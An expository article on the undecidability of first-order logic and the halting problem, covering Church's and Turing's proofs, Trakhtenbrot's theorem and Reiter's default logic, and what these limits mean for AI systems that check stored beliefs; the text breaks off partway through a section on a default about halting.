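# What undecidability implies for AI systems that check their own beliefs

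## Beliefs, invalidation conditions and the kinds of question a procedure can answer

A kind of question is undecidable if no single procedure, however long it runs, answers every question of that kind correctly. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved that no program can take an arbitrary sentence of first-order logic, the standard formal language for reasoning about objects and their relations, and always report correctly whether it is a logical truth. The result matters for any AI system that stores and checks beliefs, because whether a belief follows from the system's premises and whether anything in the store counts against it are both questions about logical consequence. How much the result limits such a system depends on what the system is checking and what counts as an answer.

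### Beliefs as stored sentences

The simplest formal way to represent a believer is as a set of sentences. The system believes a sentence if it is in the set, and changes its mind when the set changes. Researchers use this representation in belief revision, a field that took shape in the 1980s between computer science and philosophy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision*, sentences do not capture every aspect of belief but are the best general-purpose representation available. They work well for an AI agent that writes "the test server runs version 4.2" to a memory file and reads the line back a week later. They are a poor way to represent what a language model has absorbed into its weights, and results about stored sentences apply to that material only where the model puts it into words.

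Most theories also idealize the set by assuming that it is closed under logical consequence, so it already contains every sentence that follows from it. This would make the believer logically omniscient. In 1991 the philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a more modest reading, on which the closed set contains what someone is committed to believing, and what she actually believes is a smaller collection. A machine stores only a finite list of sentences but has infinitely many commitments, and it has to work out what they are.

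Three questions about a stored belief are easily confused: whether it is true, whether it follows from the premises, and whether the system should now withdraw it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a reader comes to believe from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then gives up both beliefs when a knowledgeable friend tells her that the book is a historical novel. The historical Cleopatra did have a daughter, so that belief was true. It also followed from the reader's premises that the book gives Cleopatra a daughter and that the book is accurate about her. The reader was still right to withdraw the belief, because she had lost the second premise and had no other support for the conclusion. Conversely, a false belief can follow validly from a false premise, and the believer may not yet have a reason to withdraw it.

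A formal property of logical consequence, called monotony, explains why the second and third questions are distinct. Let Cn(A) be the set of all consequences of a set of sentences A. If every member of A is also in B, then every member of Cn(A) is also in Cn(B). Adding premises therefore never removes a consequence, so a belief that strictly follows from certain premises remains secure for as long as the system keeps them. Systems may still need to withdraw beliefs because they lose premises, and because many useful beliefs never strictly followed from any premises and rest on assumptions about what is normal.

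### Invalidation conditions

An invalidation condition for a belief is a fact or argument that, if it held, would require the system to withdraw the belief. It may contradict the belief or only remove the grounds for it. For example, if a system believes that Cleopatra had a daughter because it read so in a book, "The book is a novel" is an invalidation condition for that belief, even though she could still have had one.

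One source of such conditions is new information from outside. Belief revision theory concentrates on this source, and its dominant model, named AGM after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985, has three operations on a closed set K. Contraction, K ÷ p, removes the sentence p along with enough else that p no longer follows. Expansion, K + p, adds p and all the consequences of the enlarged set. Revision, K * p, adds p and gives up whatever it must to keep the result free of contradiction. The model defines revision through the other two:

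K * p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

Here ¬p means "not p". If the store entails that a pump is off and a trusted sensor reports that it is on, the system first retracts enough beliefs that the store no longer entails "the pump is off", and then adds the report.

The other source is an argument that the system could already build from what it holds. Suppose a maintenance database has acquired four sentences over several years: Harlan built every pump in hall 3; Harlan built no pumps after 2009; pump 12 stands in hall 3; pump 12 dates from 2015. Any three of these can be true together, but not all four, so at least one has to be withdrawn, although nothing new has arrived since the last entry. The system will not detect the conflict until some process considers all four sentences together.

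The AGM model cannot represent this kind of discovery, because a closed set already contains everything that follows from its members. Its treatment of outside information relies on the same idealization. One of its rules for revision is that if ¬p is not in K, then revising by p amounts to simply adding p. Since K is closed, this condition means that no combination of sentences in K entails ¬p. A program that applies the rule to a finite store of sentences has to establish that the store does not entail ¬p before it adds p. So even a system that checks its beliefs only against incoming reports has to determine what those beliefs entail.

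### Interpretation, entailment and proof

First-order logic makes "follows from" precise. Its sentences are built from names for objects, predicates for properties and relations, the connectives "and", "or", "not" and "if … then", and the quantifiers ∀x ("for every object x") and ∃x ("there is an object x"). "Every pump is noisy" is written ∀x (Pump(x) → Noisy(x)).

Such a sentence is true or false only under an interpretation, which specifies a collection of objects and what the names and predicates stand for. For example, ∀x ∃y R(x, y) says that everything bears the relation R to something. If the objects are the whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, and R(x, y) means that x is smaller than y, the sentence is true. If the objects are instead the whole numbers from 0 to 9, it is false, because no number in the collection is larger than 9.

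A sentence is *valid* if it is true under every interpretation. For example, ∃y ∀x R(x, y) → ∀x ∃y R(x, y) is valid, because if everything bears R to one particular thing, then everything bears R to something. The converse is not valid. It is false when R(x, y) means "x is less than y" over the whole numbers, because every number has a larger one but no number is larger than all of them.

People who write about memory for AI agents often call a stored fact "valid" when it still holds today. In the sections that follow, such a fact is *current*, and "valid" always has its logical meaning. An invalidation condition is a reason to withdraw a belief. The belief need not have been logically valid, and few beliefs about pumps or servers are.

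Premises *entail* a sentence if the sentence is true under every interpretation that makes all the premises true. For example, "every pump is noisy" and "unit 12 is a pump" entail "unit 12 is noisy". A finite list of premises A₁, …, Aₙ entails B exactly when the sentence "if A₁ and … and Aₙ, then B" is valid. A procedure for checking validity would therefore also check entailment from finitely many premises, and vice versa.

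A *proof* is a finite list of lines in which each line is a premise, an axiom of logic, or the result of applying a fixed rule to earlier lines. The pump argument takes four:

1. ∀x (Pump(x) → Noisy(x)), a premise
2. Pump(12), a premise
3. Pump(12) → Noisy(12), from line 1, with 12 in place of x
4. Noisy(12), from lines 2 and 3

A program can check a proof mechanically by comparing each line with the rules and stopping after the last one, but a search for a proof may run forever if no proof exists.

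A set of sentences is *consistent* if no contradiction follows from it. The two premises above are inconsistent with "unit 12 is not noisy", but any two of the three sentences are consistent. Consistency is also entailment in another form, because premises entail B exactly when the premises together with "not B" are inconsistent.

Entailment concerns all interpretations, and no program could check them all, because there are infinitely many and most are themselves infinite. Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem, which he proved in 1929, makes this unnecessary by showing that whenever premises entail a sentence, there is a proof of that sentence from those premises. (His better-known incompleteness theorems, published in 1931, concern what particular sets of axioms about arithmetic leave unproved.) The converse, that proofs never lead from true premises to a false conclusion, is easy to verify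 rule by rule. Validity is therefore equivalent to the existence of a proof, which is a finite object that a program can recognise. The same two properties are useful for describing reasoning systems generally. A reasoner or checker is *sound* if it never endorses a wrong answer, and *complete* if it eventually finds every right answer of the kind it looks for.

### Decidable and semi-decidable questions

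Turing gave the standard definition of a program. A Turing machine has a finite table of instructions and an unlimited tape divided into cells. At each step it reads the symbol in one cell, writes a symbol there, moves one cell left or right, and goes to the next instruction specified by the table. It either reaches an instruction to stop or runs forever. The machine is very slow, but ordinary programming languages, given unlimited memory, compute exactly the same things, and nobody has found a step-by-step method that a Turing machine cannot carry out. A proof that no Turing machine can do a task therefore counts as a proof that no program can.

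A type of question is *decidable* if one procedure always stops with the correct yes or no. Validity in propositional logic, which has connectives but no quantifiers, is decidable because a program can try every combination of true and false for the basic statements in a sentence. A sentence with n basic statements has 2ⁿ combinations, or about a billion when n is 30, so a decidable question can still take a long time to answer.

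A type of question is *semi-decidable* if a procedure eventually confirms every yes but may run forever when the answer is no. Validity in first-order logic is semi-decidable because, by the completeness theorem, every valid sentence has a proof. The procedure generates all possible lists of lines, in order of length, and checks whether each is a proof of the sentence. If the sentence is valid, the search eventually finds a proof. Otherwise it may run forever, and an observer can never tell from the search alone whether no proof exists or the search has not yet reached one.

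Some semi-decidable types of question are also decidable. If one program confirms every yes and another confirms every no, alternating between them one step at a time settles every case, because one of them must stop. For first-order validity, the second program does not exist, which is another way of stating what Church and Turing proved.

Both terms apply to types of question, not to single questions. For any single yes-or-no question, either a program that just prints "yes" or one that just prints "no" is correct. Even if nobody knows which, a correct procedure exists, and that is all the definition requires. Mathematicians also call a statement "undecidable" when a given set of axioms neither proves nor refutes it, but *independent* is a less confusing word for this.

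### An example: Goldbach's conjecture

Christian Goldbach raised the best-known example of an endless check in a letter to Leonhard Euler in 1742. The web page *Goldbach conjecture verification* states the modern form of his conjecture, that every even number larger than two is the sum of two primes. A pair of primes that add up to n is called a Goldbach partition of n.

For any particular n the question is decidable, because the test takes a finite number of steps. To test 98, we subtract each odd prime in turn and check whether the remainder is prime. Subtracting 3, 5, 7, 11, 13 and 17 leaves 95, 93, 91, 87, 85 and 81, none of which is prime. Subtracting 19 leaves 79, which is prime, so the test ends there. If every odd prime up to 49 had failed, 98 would have been a counterexample.

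A program can run this test on 4, 6, 8 and so on, stopping at the first number that fails. If the conjecture is false, the program stops and outputs the counterexample. If it is true, the program runs forever, and at any point it has confirmed only finitely many cases. Whether this program stops is an instance of the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever stops on a given input.

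Goldbach's conjecture had been checked up to 10⁴ in the nineteenth century, according to *GoldbachGPU* (2026), a paper on software for such tests. Oliveira e Silva, Herzog and Pardi (2014), in *Empirical verification of the even Goldbach conjecture and computation of prime gaps*, confirmed it for all even numbers up to 4 × 10¹⁸. In September 2026, Llorente-Saguer, in *A Lock-Free, GPU-Resident Architecture for the Verification of Goldbach's Conjecture*, reported a run to 10¹³ in 3,246 seconds on a single graphics card. At that time, 4 × 10¹⁸ was still the peer-reviewed record and the conjecture was still unproven. Individual tests are usually short. In a sample of a million consecutive even numbers starting at 10¹², the program tried 15.4 primes on average before it found two that added up to the number.

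Llorente-Saguer's program also shows how a limited search can leave a question open even for one number. It tries primes only up to 10⁸. If it found no partition, it would report a failure, and someone would have to search exhaustively before calling the number a counterexample. No run reached that stage, but no theorem rules it out.

Suppose a system stores Goldbach's conjecture as a belief, alongside the usual axioms of arithmetic. Nobody knows whether the conjecture is true or whether it follows from the axioms, though if it does follow, a search through all proofs will eventually find a proof. The obvious invalidation condition is an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes. The system could learn of such a number from outside, perhaps from a mathematician's announcement, or derive the counterexample from its own beliefs. If such a number exists, the axioms already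 entail that it is not the sum of two primes, because checking this takes only a finite calculation that the axioms suffice to carry out. The system could therefore have derived the refutation from the beliefs it started with.

Searching for a proof of a conjecture and for a counterexample in parallel may never produce an answer. If the conjecture is true but has no proof from the axioms, both searches run forever.

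More modest beliefs about the same subject can also call for revision. The September version of Llorente-Saguer's paper corrects two defects in the software behind the first version, withdraws some of the timings, and reports a new verification of the range with the repaired program. A system that had accepted "every even number from 4 to 10¹³ has a partition" solely because of the first version had reason to withdraw the belief when it learned of the defects, and to restore it when it learned of the new run. The belief was true throughout, as a far larger computation by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues had already established.

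## Why no procedure decides validity

No program can determine, for every program, whether it ever stops. If one could, it would settle Goldbach's conjecture by determining whether the search for a counterexample ever ends. No program decides validity in first-order logic either, because anyone with a validity test could turn it into a halting test.

### The halting problem

A program is a finite text, so one program can take another as its input, as a compiler does. A program can even take its own text as input. Suppose there were a program H that takes a program p and an input x, always stops, and outputs "yes" if p stops on x and "no" if p runs forever on x. With H as a subroutine, we could write a program q that takes any program p and does the following:

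1. Run H on the program p, with p's own text as the input.
2. If H outputs "yes", go into an endless loop.
3. If H outputs "no", stop.

So q stops on p exactly when p does not stop on its own text. When q runs on its own text, H has to output in step 1 whether q stops on q. If H outputs "yes", q goes into the loop and never stops. If H outputs "no", q stops immediately. Both outputs are wrong, which contradicts the assumption that H is always right, so there is no such program.

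The proof holds however H works, whether H simulates p, analyses p's code or uses a trained neural network.

### Writing a machine's run as a sentence

The undecidability of validity follows from this by *reduction*, which means translating every question of one type into a question of another type with the same answer. Here, "does this machine stop?" becomes "is this sentence valid?". A small machine is enough to show how the translation works.

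The machine's tape has cells numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, and each cell is either blank or marked. The machine has two states, A and B. It starts in state A at cell 0 with every cell blank, and it has two instructions:

- In state A at a blank cell, mark the cell, move one cell right and go to state B.
- In state B at a blank cell, mark the cell, move one cell left and go to state A.

The machine has no instruction for a marked cell, so it stops when it reaches one. It marks cell 0 and moves to cell 1, then marks cell 1 and moves back to cell 0, which is already marked, so it stops after two steps.

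To describe the run in first-order logic, let A(t, x) mean that after t steps the machine is in state A at cell x, and let B(t, x) mean the same for state B. Let M(t, x) mean that cell x has a mark after t steps. These predicates simplify a scheme from the Open Logic Project, an open-source logic textbook. The name 0 stands for the first time and the first cell, and x′ stands for whatever comes directly after x, so 0′ is 1 and 0′′ is 2. The symbols ∧, ∨ and ↔ mean "and", "or" and "if and only if". Five axioms describe the machine:

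1. ∀x ¬(x′ = 0)
2. ∀x ∀y (x′ = y′ → x = y)
3. A(0, 0) ∧ ∀x ¬M(0, x)
4. ∀t ∀x (A(t, x) ∧ ¬M(t, x) → B(t′, x′) ∧ M(t′, x) ∧ ∀y (¬(y = x) → (M(t′, y) ↔ M(t, y))))
5. ∀t ∀x (B(t, x′) ∧ ¬M(t, x′) → A(t′, x) ∧ M(t′, x′) ∧ ∀y (¬(y = x′) → (M(t′, y) ↔ M(t, y))))

Axioms 1 and 2 ensure that 0, 0′, 0′′ and so on are all different. Axiom 3 gives the starting position. Axioms 4 and 5 express the two instructions, and the long clause at the end of each states that every other cell stays as it was. One more sentence, D, states that the machine at some time reaches a marked cell and therefore stops:

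D: ∃t ∃x ((A(t, x) ∨ B(t, x)) ∧ M(t, x))

The translation of the halting question is the sentence S, "if axioms 1 to 5 hold, then D".

S is valid. Take any interpretation that makes the five axioms true. By axiom 3, A(0, 0) is true and M(0, 0) is false. Axiom 4, with 0 for both t and x, then gives B(0′, 0′) and M(0′, 0), so after one step the machine is in state B at cell 1 and cell 0 has a mark. Cell 1 is different from cell 0 by axiom 1, and it started blank, so by the last clause of axiom 4 it is still blank. Axiom 5, with 0′ for t and 0 for x, gives A(0′′, 0), and its last clause preserves the mark on cell 0, which gives M(0′′, 0), so D is true. This derivation did not depend on what the objects were or what the predicates meant, so D is true in every interpretation in which the axioms are.

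Now change one word of the program, so that the machine moves right in state B instead of left. It then marks one cell after another and never stops. The new axiom 5 is:

∀t ∀x (B(t, x) ∧ ¬M(t, x) → A(t′, x′) ∧ M(t′, x) ∧ ∀y (¬(y = x) → (M(t′, y) ↔ M(t, y))))

This time S is not valid, and the machine's run provides a counterexample. Let the objects be the whole numbers and give the predicates their intended meanings. All five axioms are true because they correctly describe what the machine does, but D is false because the machine never reaches a marked cell. Other interpretations may make both the axioms and D true, but one counterexample is enough to make S invalid.

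Both arguments work for every machine. If a machine stops after n steps, its axioms entail a full description of the tape, position and state after each step, and the final description entails D. If it never stops, its actual run makes the axioms true and D false. S is therefore valid exactly when the machine stops. For a machine that starts with an input on its tape, axiom 3 lists the marked cells. The construction requires a machine that never tries to move left from cell 0, but a programmer can rewrite any machine to obey this rule. Standard textbook treatments, such as Burgess's *The Undecidability of First-Order Logic* (2012), give the recipe for any machine and any input.

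S can be written mechanically for any machine, so a program that decided validity would let us decide whether the machine stops by testing S. Since no program decides halting, no program decides validity. Nor can a program decide whether a finite list of premises entails a conclusion, because it could then decide whether the axioms entail D, and so whether the machine stops. For a program that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture and stops if it finds one, S is a sentence of pure logic that is valid exactly if the conjecture is false.

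### What Church and Turing each proved

The question was already famous as the *Entscheidungsproblem* (German for "decision problem"), which David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann had posed in 1928. Church answered it first, using the λ-calculus rather than machines. The λ-calculus is a notation for functions with a few rules for rewriting one expression as another. Some expressions can be rewritten into a normal form, in which nothing is left to simplify, and others have none. In the first of two papers from 1936, Church proved that no procedure can determine which expressions have a normal form.

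The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computability and the Church-Turing Thesis* outlines his argument. Suppose there were such a procedure, and list all the expressions that have a normal form as A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on. Define a function E by applying Aₙ to the number n. If the result is a number m, E(n) is m + 1, and otherwise E(n) is 1. The supposed procedure would make E computable, so some expression on the list, say Aₖ, would have to express E. But E is defined so that E(k) differs from the result of applying Aₖ to k. As with the program q, the contradiction comes from applying something to itself and then changing the result.

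The second paper, Church's *A Note on the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936), extends the result to first-order logic in two pages. Church added symbols and finitely many axioms to the logic, enough to describe the rewriting of λ-expressions, and showed that no procedure decides which sentences are provable in the enlarged system. He then combined the added axioms into one sentence, U, replacing the new symbols with variables. A sentence is provable in the enlarged system exactly when "if U, then that sentence", with the same replacements, is provable in first-order logic alone. A decision procedure for first-order logic would therefore also decide provability in the enlarged system, which Church had shown to be impossible.

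Strictly, this result concerns provability. A footnote in Church's note connects it to validity through Gödel's completeness theorem. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Church objected that the theorem is not constructive, and he did not consider the question about validity fully settled. In 1973 he added a note that avoids the theorem. The argument from the two-state machine works directly with interpretations, so it does not need the theorem either.

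Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, reached the same conclusion independently. The London Mathematical Society received his paper on 28 May 1936, six weeks after Church's note reached its journal. Turing introduced the machines now named after him, described a universal machine that can imitate any other from its description, and argued that such machines can calculate anything a person could by following rules. In an appendix dated August 1936, he outlined a proof that his machines and Church's λ-calculus compute the same things, which means the two theorems rule out the same class of procedures.

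Turing's paper does not contain the halting proof that many textbooks credit to it. Hamkins and Nenu (2024) point out in *Did Turing Prove the Undecidability of the Halting Problem?* that Turing's machines are supposed to run forever, printing the digits of a number, and that the word "halt" does not occur in his paper. Stephen Kleene published the familiar self-referential argument in 1952, and Martin Davis introduced the name "halting problem" in 1958.

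Turing first proved that no machine can determine which machines are *circle-free*, meaning that they print infinitely many digits. If some machine could, he argued, we could use it to build another machine that goes through the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, treating each as the coded description of a machine. When it finds the first circle-free machine, it calculates and prints the first digit of that machine's output. For the second it prints the second digit, and so on. Each stage ends after finitely many steps, so the new machine is circle-free, and at some stage it reaches its own number. It then has to calculate a digit of its own output, and the only instruction for finding that digit is to calculate it. It never finishes the stage, so it is not circle-free, which is a contradiction. Turing knew of a shorter proof but worried that it might leave readers feeling that "there must be something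 wrong".

From this he derived that no machine can determine whether a given machine ever prints the symbol 0. Suppose one could. For any machine, we can make a series of altered copies, where the first copy prints a different symbol in place of the original's first 0, the second copy in place of its first two, and so on. If the original prints only five 0s, the fifth copy prints none. We could build a second machine that tests each copy in turn and prints a 0 if it finds one that never prints 0. Testing this second machine would determine whether the original prints 0 infinitely often. The same method works for the symbol 1, so the two tests together would determine whether a machine prints infinitely many digits, which no machine can determine.

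Turing reduced the printing problem, rather than the halting problem, to logic. For each machine he wrote a formula expressing that, if the machine works as described, 0 appears somewhere on its tape. He proved in two lemmas that the formula is provable exactly when the machine prints 0. The lemmas correspond to the two halves of the argument about S.

Hamkins and Nenu note that the printing and halting problems are easy to translate into each other. To turn a halting question into a printing question, we change the program so that it prints a special symbol just before it stops and at no other time. They conclude that it is reasonable, with a qualification, to credit Turing with the undecidability of the halting problem, because he supplied all the ideas the proof needs, but that it is wrong to say the proof is in his paper.

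### Proof search and time limits

Validity remains semi-decidable, because a search through all possible proofs eventually finds a proof of every valid sentence. Turing described such a search in a footnote. A proof comes from a series of choices about which rule or axiom to use next, and we can break each choice into choices between 0 and 1. Every proof then corresponds to a string of 0s and 1s, and a machine can work through the strings in order.

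Searching for proofs of a sentence and its negation at the same time would decide validity if one of the proofs always existed, as Turing also observed. In pure logic, often neither exists. "Every pump is noisy" is true in some interpretations and false in others, so neither it nor its negation is valid, and both searches run forever. Church's theorem implies that no search for invalidity succeeds in every case, since such a search, combined with the proof search, would decide validity.

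The theorem also sets a limit on what a time limit can achieve. Suppose there were a computable function f such that every valid sentence with n symbols had a proof of at most f(n) symbols. We could then decide validity in four steps:

1. Count the symbols in the sentence, which gives n.
2. Compute f(n).
3. List every string of at most f(n) symbols and check whether it is a proof of the sentence. There are only finitely many such strings, because we can write proofs in a finite alphabet.
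4. If one of them is a proof, output "valid", and otherwise output "not valid".

Since no procedure decides validity, there is no such f. This holds for any proof system in which a program can check proofs.

Only finitely many valid sentences have n symbols, and each has a shortest proof, so these shortest proofs have a maximum length, L(n). The function L is well defined, but no program computes it, and no computable function stays above it. Some valid sentences have no proof within the bound f(n), even when f(n) is 2ⁿ or a tower of n exponents (2 to the power 2 to the power 2 and so on). There must be infinitely many such sentences, because if there were only finitely many, we could list them in a table and the four steps would again decide validity.

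Suppose a system limits each check to a number of steps calculated from the length of the sentence. However generous the limit, the system will run out of steps on infinitely many valid sentences before it can write down a proof. If it treats every timeout as showing that the sentence is not valid, it will make mistakes. It remains sound only if it records the result as "no proof found". The theorem does not determine how often valid sentences time out in practice, and it may be rare.

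### Single sentences and whole classes

The theorem rules out only a single program that answers correctly for every sentence. It does not make any particular sentence unanswerable. Short arguments showed that the sentence S for the original two-state machine is valid and that the sentence for the altered machine is not. A table of the right answers would settle any finite collection of sentences.

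Turing defined an infinite sequence of digits, δ, whose nth digit is 1 if the machine with number n is circle-free and 0 otherwise. No program computes the whole sequence. Turing noted that, as far as anyone knew, it might be possible to calculate any given number of its digits, "but not by a uniform process". After a certain number of digits, calculating more would require an essentially new method.

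The program q gives a specific case that a given halting checker cannot decide. Suppose H is now a real checker that is sound but sometimes runs forever without an output. We build q from H as before and run q on its own text. Either output from H would be wrong, as in the original proof, so H, being sound, gives none. This leaves q waiting in step 1 forever, so q does not stop on its own text. H cannot establish this, but anyone who knows that H is sound can, by this reasoning.

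We could add this fact to H as a special case. The new checker, H₂, is also sound and answers one more question. But we can build a program q₂ from H₂ in the same way, and H₂ gives no output about q₂ running on its own text. The same applies to a sound checker for validity. We can turn it into a halting checker, build q from that, and write the sentence S for q running on its own text. S is not valid, and the validity checker never reports this.

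No single question in this series is beyond reach, but each repair leaves another one open.

### Finite computers

One could object that theorems about machines with an unlimited tape do not apply to real computers, which have finite memory. Hibbard (2015) makes a general form of this objection in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*. He cites physicist Seth Lloyd's estimate that the observable universe can hold at most 10¹²⁰ bits of information, and he allows 10¹²⁴ bits for the next trillion years. He argues that infinite sets unnecessarily complicate the theory of AI agents, and that a theory using only finite sets avoids undecidability.

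In principle, Hibbard is right about halting. Consider a computer whose n bits of memory include everything that affects what it does next, and which receives no further input. It has 2ⁿ possible states, so within 2ⁿ steps it must either stop or return to an earlier state. If it returns to an earlier state, it will repeat the same steps forever. We can therefore decide whether it ever stops by running it for 2ⁿ steps and checking whether it is still running.

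But 2ⁿ grows very quickly. One kilobyte is 8,192 bits, so a computer with one kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² states, which is about 10²⁴⁶⁶. The Planck time, the shortest time that has a clear meaning in current physics, is roughly 10⁻⁴³ seconds. A checker that took one step every Planck time would complete about 3 × 10⁶² steps in a trillion years. It would need more than 10²⁴⁰³ such periods to go through all the states.

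For some programs, we can find out much sooner whether they will stop. We can run two copies of a program, one at twice the speed of the other, and compare their states after each step. If the program is in a loop, the fast copy eventually catches up with the slow one and their states match, which happens quickly if the loop is short. But a program that uses 8,000 of its bits as a counter can go through 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ different states before it stops or starts again. A programmer who reads the code may see at once which it will do, because she reasons about how the counter works, in effect finding a short proof, instead of checking the states one by one.

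The self-referential argument also applies to computers with finite memory. Suppose a checker H is always right about programs that run within n bits of memory. If q, running on its own text, also fitted within n bits, H would have to be right about q, which is impossible. So H, together with the few extra instructions in q and the text it works on, needs more than n bits. A computer can fully check smaller computers, but not every program that fits in its own memory.

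Hibbard applies the same idea to logic. If a domain has finitely many objects d₀, …, dₘ, then "for every x, φ" means "φ holds of d₀, and of d₁, and so on up to dₘ", and "there is an x such that φ" means the same with "or" in place of "and". A program can therefore remove every quantifier and calculate whether the sentence is true. To evaluate ∀x ∃y R(x, y) over 10 objects, it looks up at most 100 facts. With four nested quantifiers and a million objects, it may have to look up 10²⁴ facts.

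With this method, we can check whether a sentence is true in one interpretation that we already know completely. Hibbard acknowledges that the expanded sentences may be too long to work with, though he hopes shortcuts will help. An agent without the resources to expand them would have to search for proofs. He concedes that "there may be no decision procedure available to the agent" and that the agent may fail to prove some true statements.

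A computer's finite size also doesn't limit what its beliefs can be about. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, takes up less than a kilobyte but concerns infinitely many numbers. Hibbard accepts that a finite agent can search for proofs about infinite sets if people ask it to, but he claims that it doesn't need infinite sets to reason about whether its actions achieve its goals. If he is right, an agent can avoid undecidable questions in that reasoning only by setting a fixed limit on the size of the world it reasons about.

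### Finite domains of unlimited size

Often there is no such limit. A maintenance database always contains finitely many pumps, but nobody has set a maximum. Asking whether a set of rules guarantees some property in every possible state of the database means asking about all finite domains, however large. In 1950 Boris Trakhtenbrot proved that this type of question is undecidable too. No procedure can determine, for every first-order sentence, whether it is true in all interpretations with finitely many objects.

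Being true in every finite interpretation is weaker than being valid. Axioms 1 and 2 from the two-state machine provide an example. In a finite domain, the series 0, 0′, 0′′ and so on must eventually repeat an object, which the two axioms together rule out. The sentence "axioms 1 and 2 are not both true" is therefore true in every finite interpretation, but it is not valid, because both axioms are true of the whole numbers.

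Considering only finite interpretations also reverses which answers a search can confirm. If a sentence is false in some finite interpretation, a program can find that interpretation by trying every interpretation with one object, then every one with two, and so on. Each size has finitely many interpretations, though the number rises steeply. A single two-place predicate has 2 possible interpretations over one object, 16 over two, 512 over three and about 10³⁰ over ten. If the sentence is true in every finite interpretation, the search never ends, and no other program can confirm all such sentences.

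The proof is another reduction from halting. A run that stops uses finitely many times and cells, so a finite domain can contain a complete record of it. For any machine, we can write a sentence T stating that the objects form a line with a first and a last member and that the machine starts at the first and stops by the last. T leaves out Axioms 1 and 2 because no finite domain satisfies both. T is true in some finite interpretation exactly when the machine stops, so "not T" is true in every finite interpretation exactly when the machine runs forever. A program that could confirm every sentence that is true in all finite interpretations could therefore confirm that a machine runs forever whenever it does. Simulation can confirm that a machine stops whenever it does, so the two together would decide halting.

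First-order logic over finite domains consequently has no counterpart to Gödel's completeness theorem. No system of proofs that a program can check proves exactly the sentences that are true in every finite interpretation. There is also no computable limit on how large a domain we have to examine. A rule may hold in every database with up to a million entries and fail in a larger one. If we could compute, from a sentence, a size by which any finite counterexample must appear, we could decide whether the sentence is valid by trying every interpretation up to that size.

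## Why a system cannot confirm that nothing invalidates a belief

Even after a system proves a belief from its premises, those premises may contain something against it. For example, the maintenance database with conflicting sentences about pump 12 entails both that Harlan built the pump and that he did not. Both proofs are correct, and a system that stops after finding the first will not find the second.

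To confirm that its premises do not contradict a belief p, a system has to confirm that they do not entail "not p". Some conditions invalidate p only by removing the grounds for it, as "the book is a novel" does for a belief based on the book. For these, the system has to confirm that its premises do not entail the condition. In both cases, it has to confirm that no proof of the relevant statement from its premises exists.

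### Finding a contradiction and confirming that there is none

Inconsistency is semi-decidable because a program that works through all proofs from inconsistent premises will eventually reach one that ends in a contradiction.

No program can confirm every case of consistency. A sentence B is invalid exactly when "not B" is consistent, so such a program would also confirm every case of invalidity, which Church's theorem rules out.

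A program can still confirm consistency in many cases. An interpretation that makes all the premises true proves that they are consistent. If a finite one exists, a search through the finite interpretations will find it. This search never succeeds for axioms 1 and 2 of the two-state machine, which are true together only in infinite interpretations such as the whole numbers. We could add the whole numbers and other interpretations to the search, but no program of this kind will confirm the consistency of every consistent set.

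### Default logic

Many useful rules depend on a consistency test. For example, the rule "Pumps in hall 3 are normally Harlan's" permits the conclusion that a particular pump there is Harlan's, as long as nothing known contradicts it. In *A Logic for Default Reasoning*, Reiter (1979; journal version 1980) proposed the standard formal theory of such rules and described their conclusions as beliefs that later observations may modify or reject.

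A default has three parts, written α : β / γ.

- The prerequisite α is a sentence that the system must already have derived.
- The consistency condition β is a sentence whose negation must not be derivable.
- The consequence γ is what the system may then conclude.

For pump 12, the rule about hall 3 becomes:

Hall3(12) : Harlan(12) / Harlan(12)

If pump 12 stands in hall 3 and it is consistent to assume that Harlan built it, the system concludes that he did. A default like this one, in which the justification β and the conclusion γ are the same sentence, is *normal*. A default theory consists of a set W of facts and a set of defaults.

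It is not obvious what the system should test β against. Testing it against W alone would be too lenient, because another default might later add a sentence that contradicts β. The test has to use the system's final set of beliefs, which depends on which defaults pass the test. Reiter's solution was to define the final set as a fixed point, meaning a set that a certain construction turns back into itself. We first guess the final set, E. We then build a set in stages, using E only for the consistency tests:

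E₀ = W

Eᵢ₊₁ = all consequences of Eᵢ, together with γ for every default α : β / γ such that α is in Eᵢ and ¬β is not in E

If the stages together contain exactly the sentences in E, the guess was right and E is an *extension* of the theory. This version of the definition comes from the University of Freiburg's lecture slides *Nonmonotonic Reasoning* (2005), which point out that we can use it to check a guess but not to find one.

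A default can be applied only if its prerequisite comes from the stages built so far, which prevents circular support. Suppose there are no facts and the only defaults are a : b / b and b : a / a. The guess that contains a and b passes both consistency tests, but neither default can be applied because each needs the other's consequence first.

### Two conflicting defaults

Suppose that recent pumps normally come from another manufacturer, Brandt. The facts are that pump 12 stands in hall 3, that it is recent, and that Harlan and Brandt did not both build it:

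W = { Hall3(12), Recent(12), ¬(Harlan(12) ∧ Brandt(12)) }

The two defaults are:

1. Hall3(12) : Harlan(12) / Harlan(12)
2. Recent(12) : Brandt(12) / Brandt(12)

There are four guesses to check.

- **Harlan built it.** E contains Harlan(12) and therefore also ¬Brandt(12), which blocks default 2. Default 1 applies and adds Harlan(12). The result is E, so this is an extension.
- **Brandt built it.** By the same reasoning with the names exchanged, this is also an extension.
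- **Neither conclusion.** E contains only the consequences of W. It contains neither ¬Harlan(12) nor ¬Brandt(12), so both defaults apply, and the result is larger than E.
- **Both conclusions.** E is inconsistent, so it contains every sentence, including ¬Harlan(12) and ¬Brandt(12). Both defaults are blocked, and the result is smaller than E.

The theory therefore has two extensions. A *credulous* conclusion belongs to at least one extension, and a *skeptical* conclusion belongs to all of them. "Harlan built pump 12" is only a credulous conclusion. "Harlan or Brandt built pump 12" is a skeptical one, although the facts alone do not entail it.

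Some default theories have no extension. Marek and Nerode, in *Decision procedure for Default Logic*, give an example with no facts and the single default : ¬p / p, which has no prerequisite. If a guessed extension contains p, the default is blocked and nothing else supports p. If it does not contain p, the default applies and adds it. Reiter proved that a theory always has an extension if all its defaults are normal.

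### A default about halting

Now let W consist of the five axioms that describe a machine, and let D again be the sentence stating that the machine stops. The only default is:

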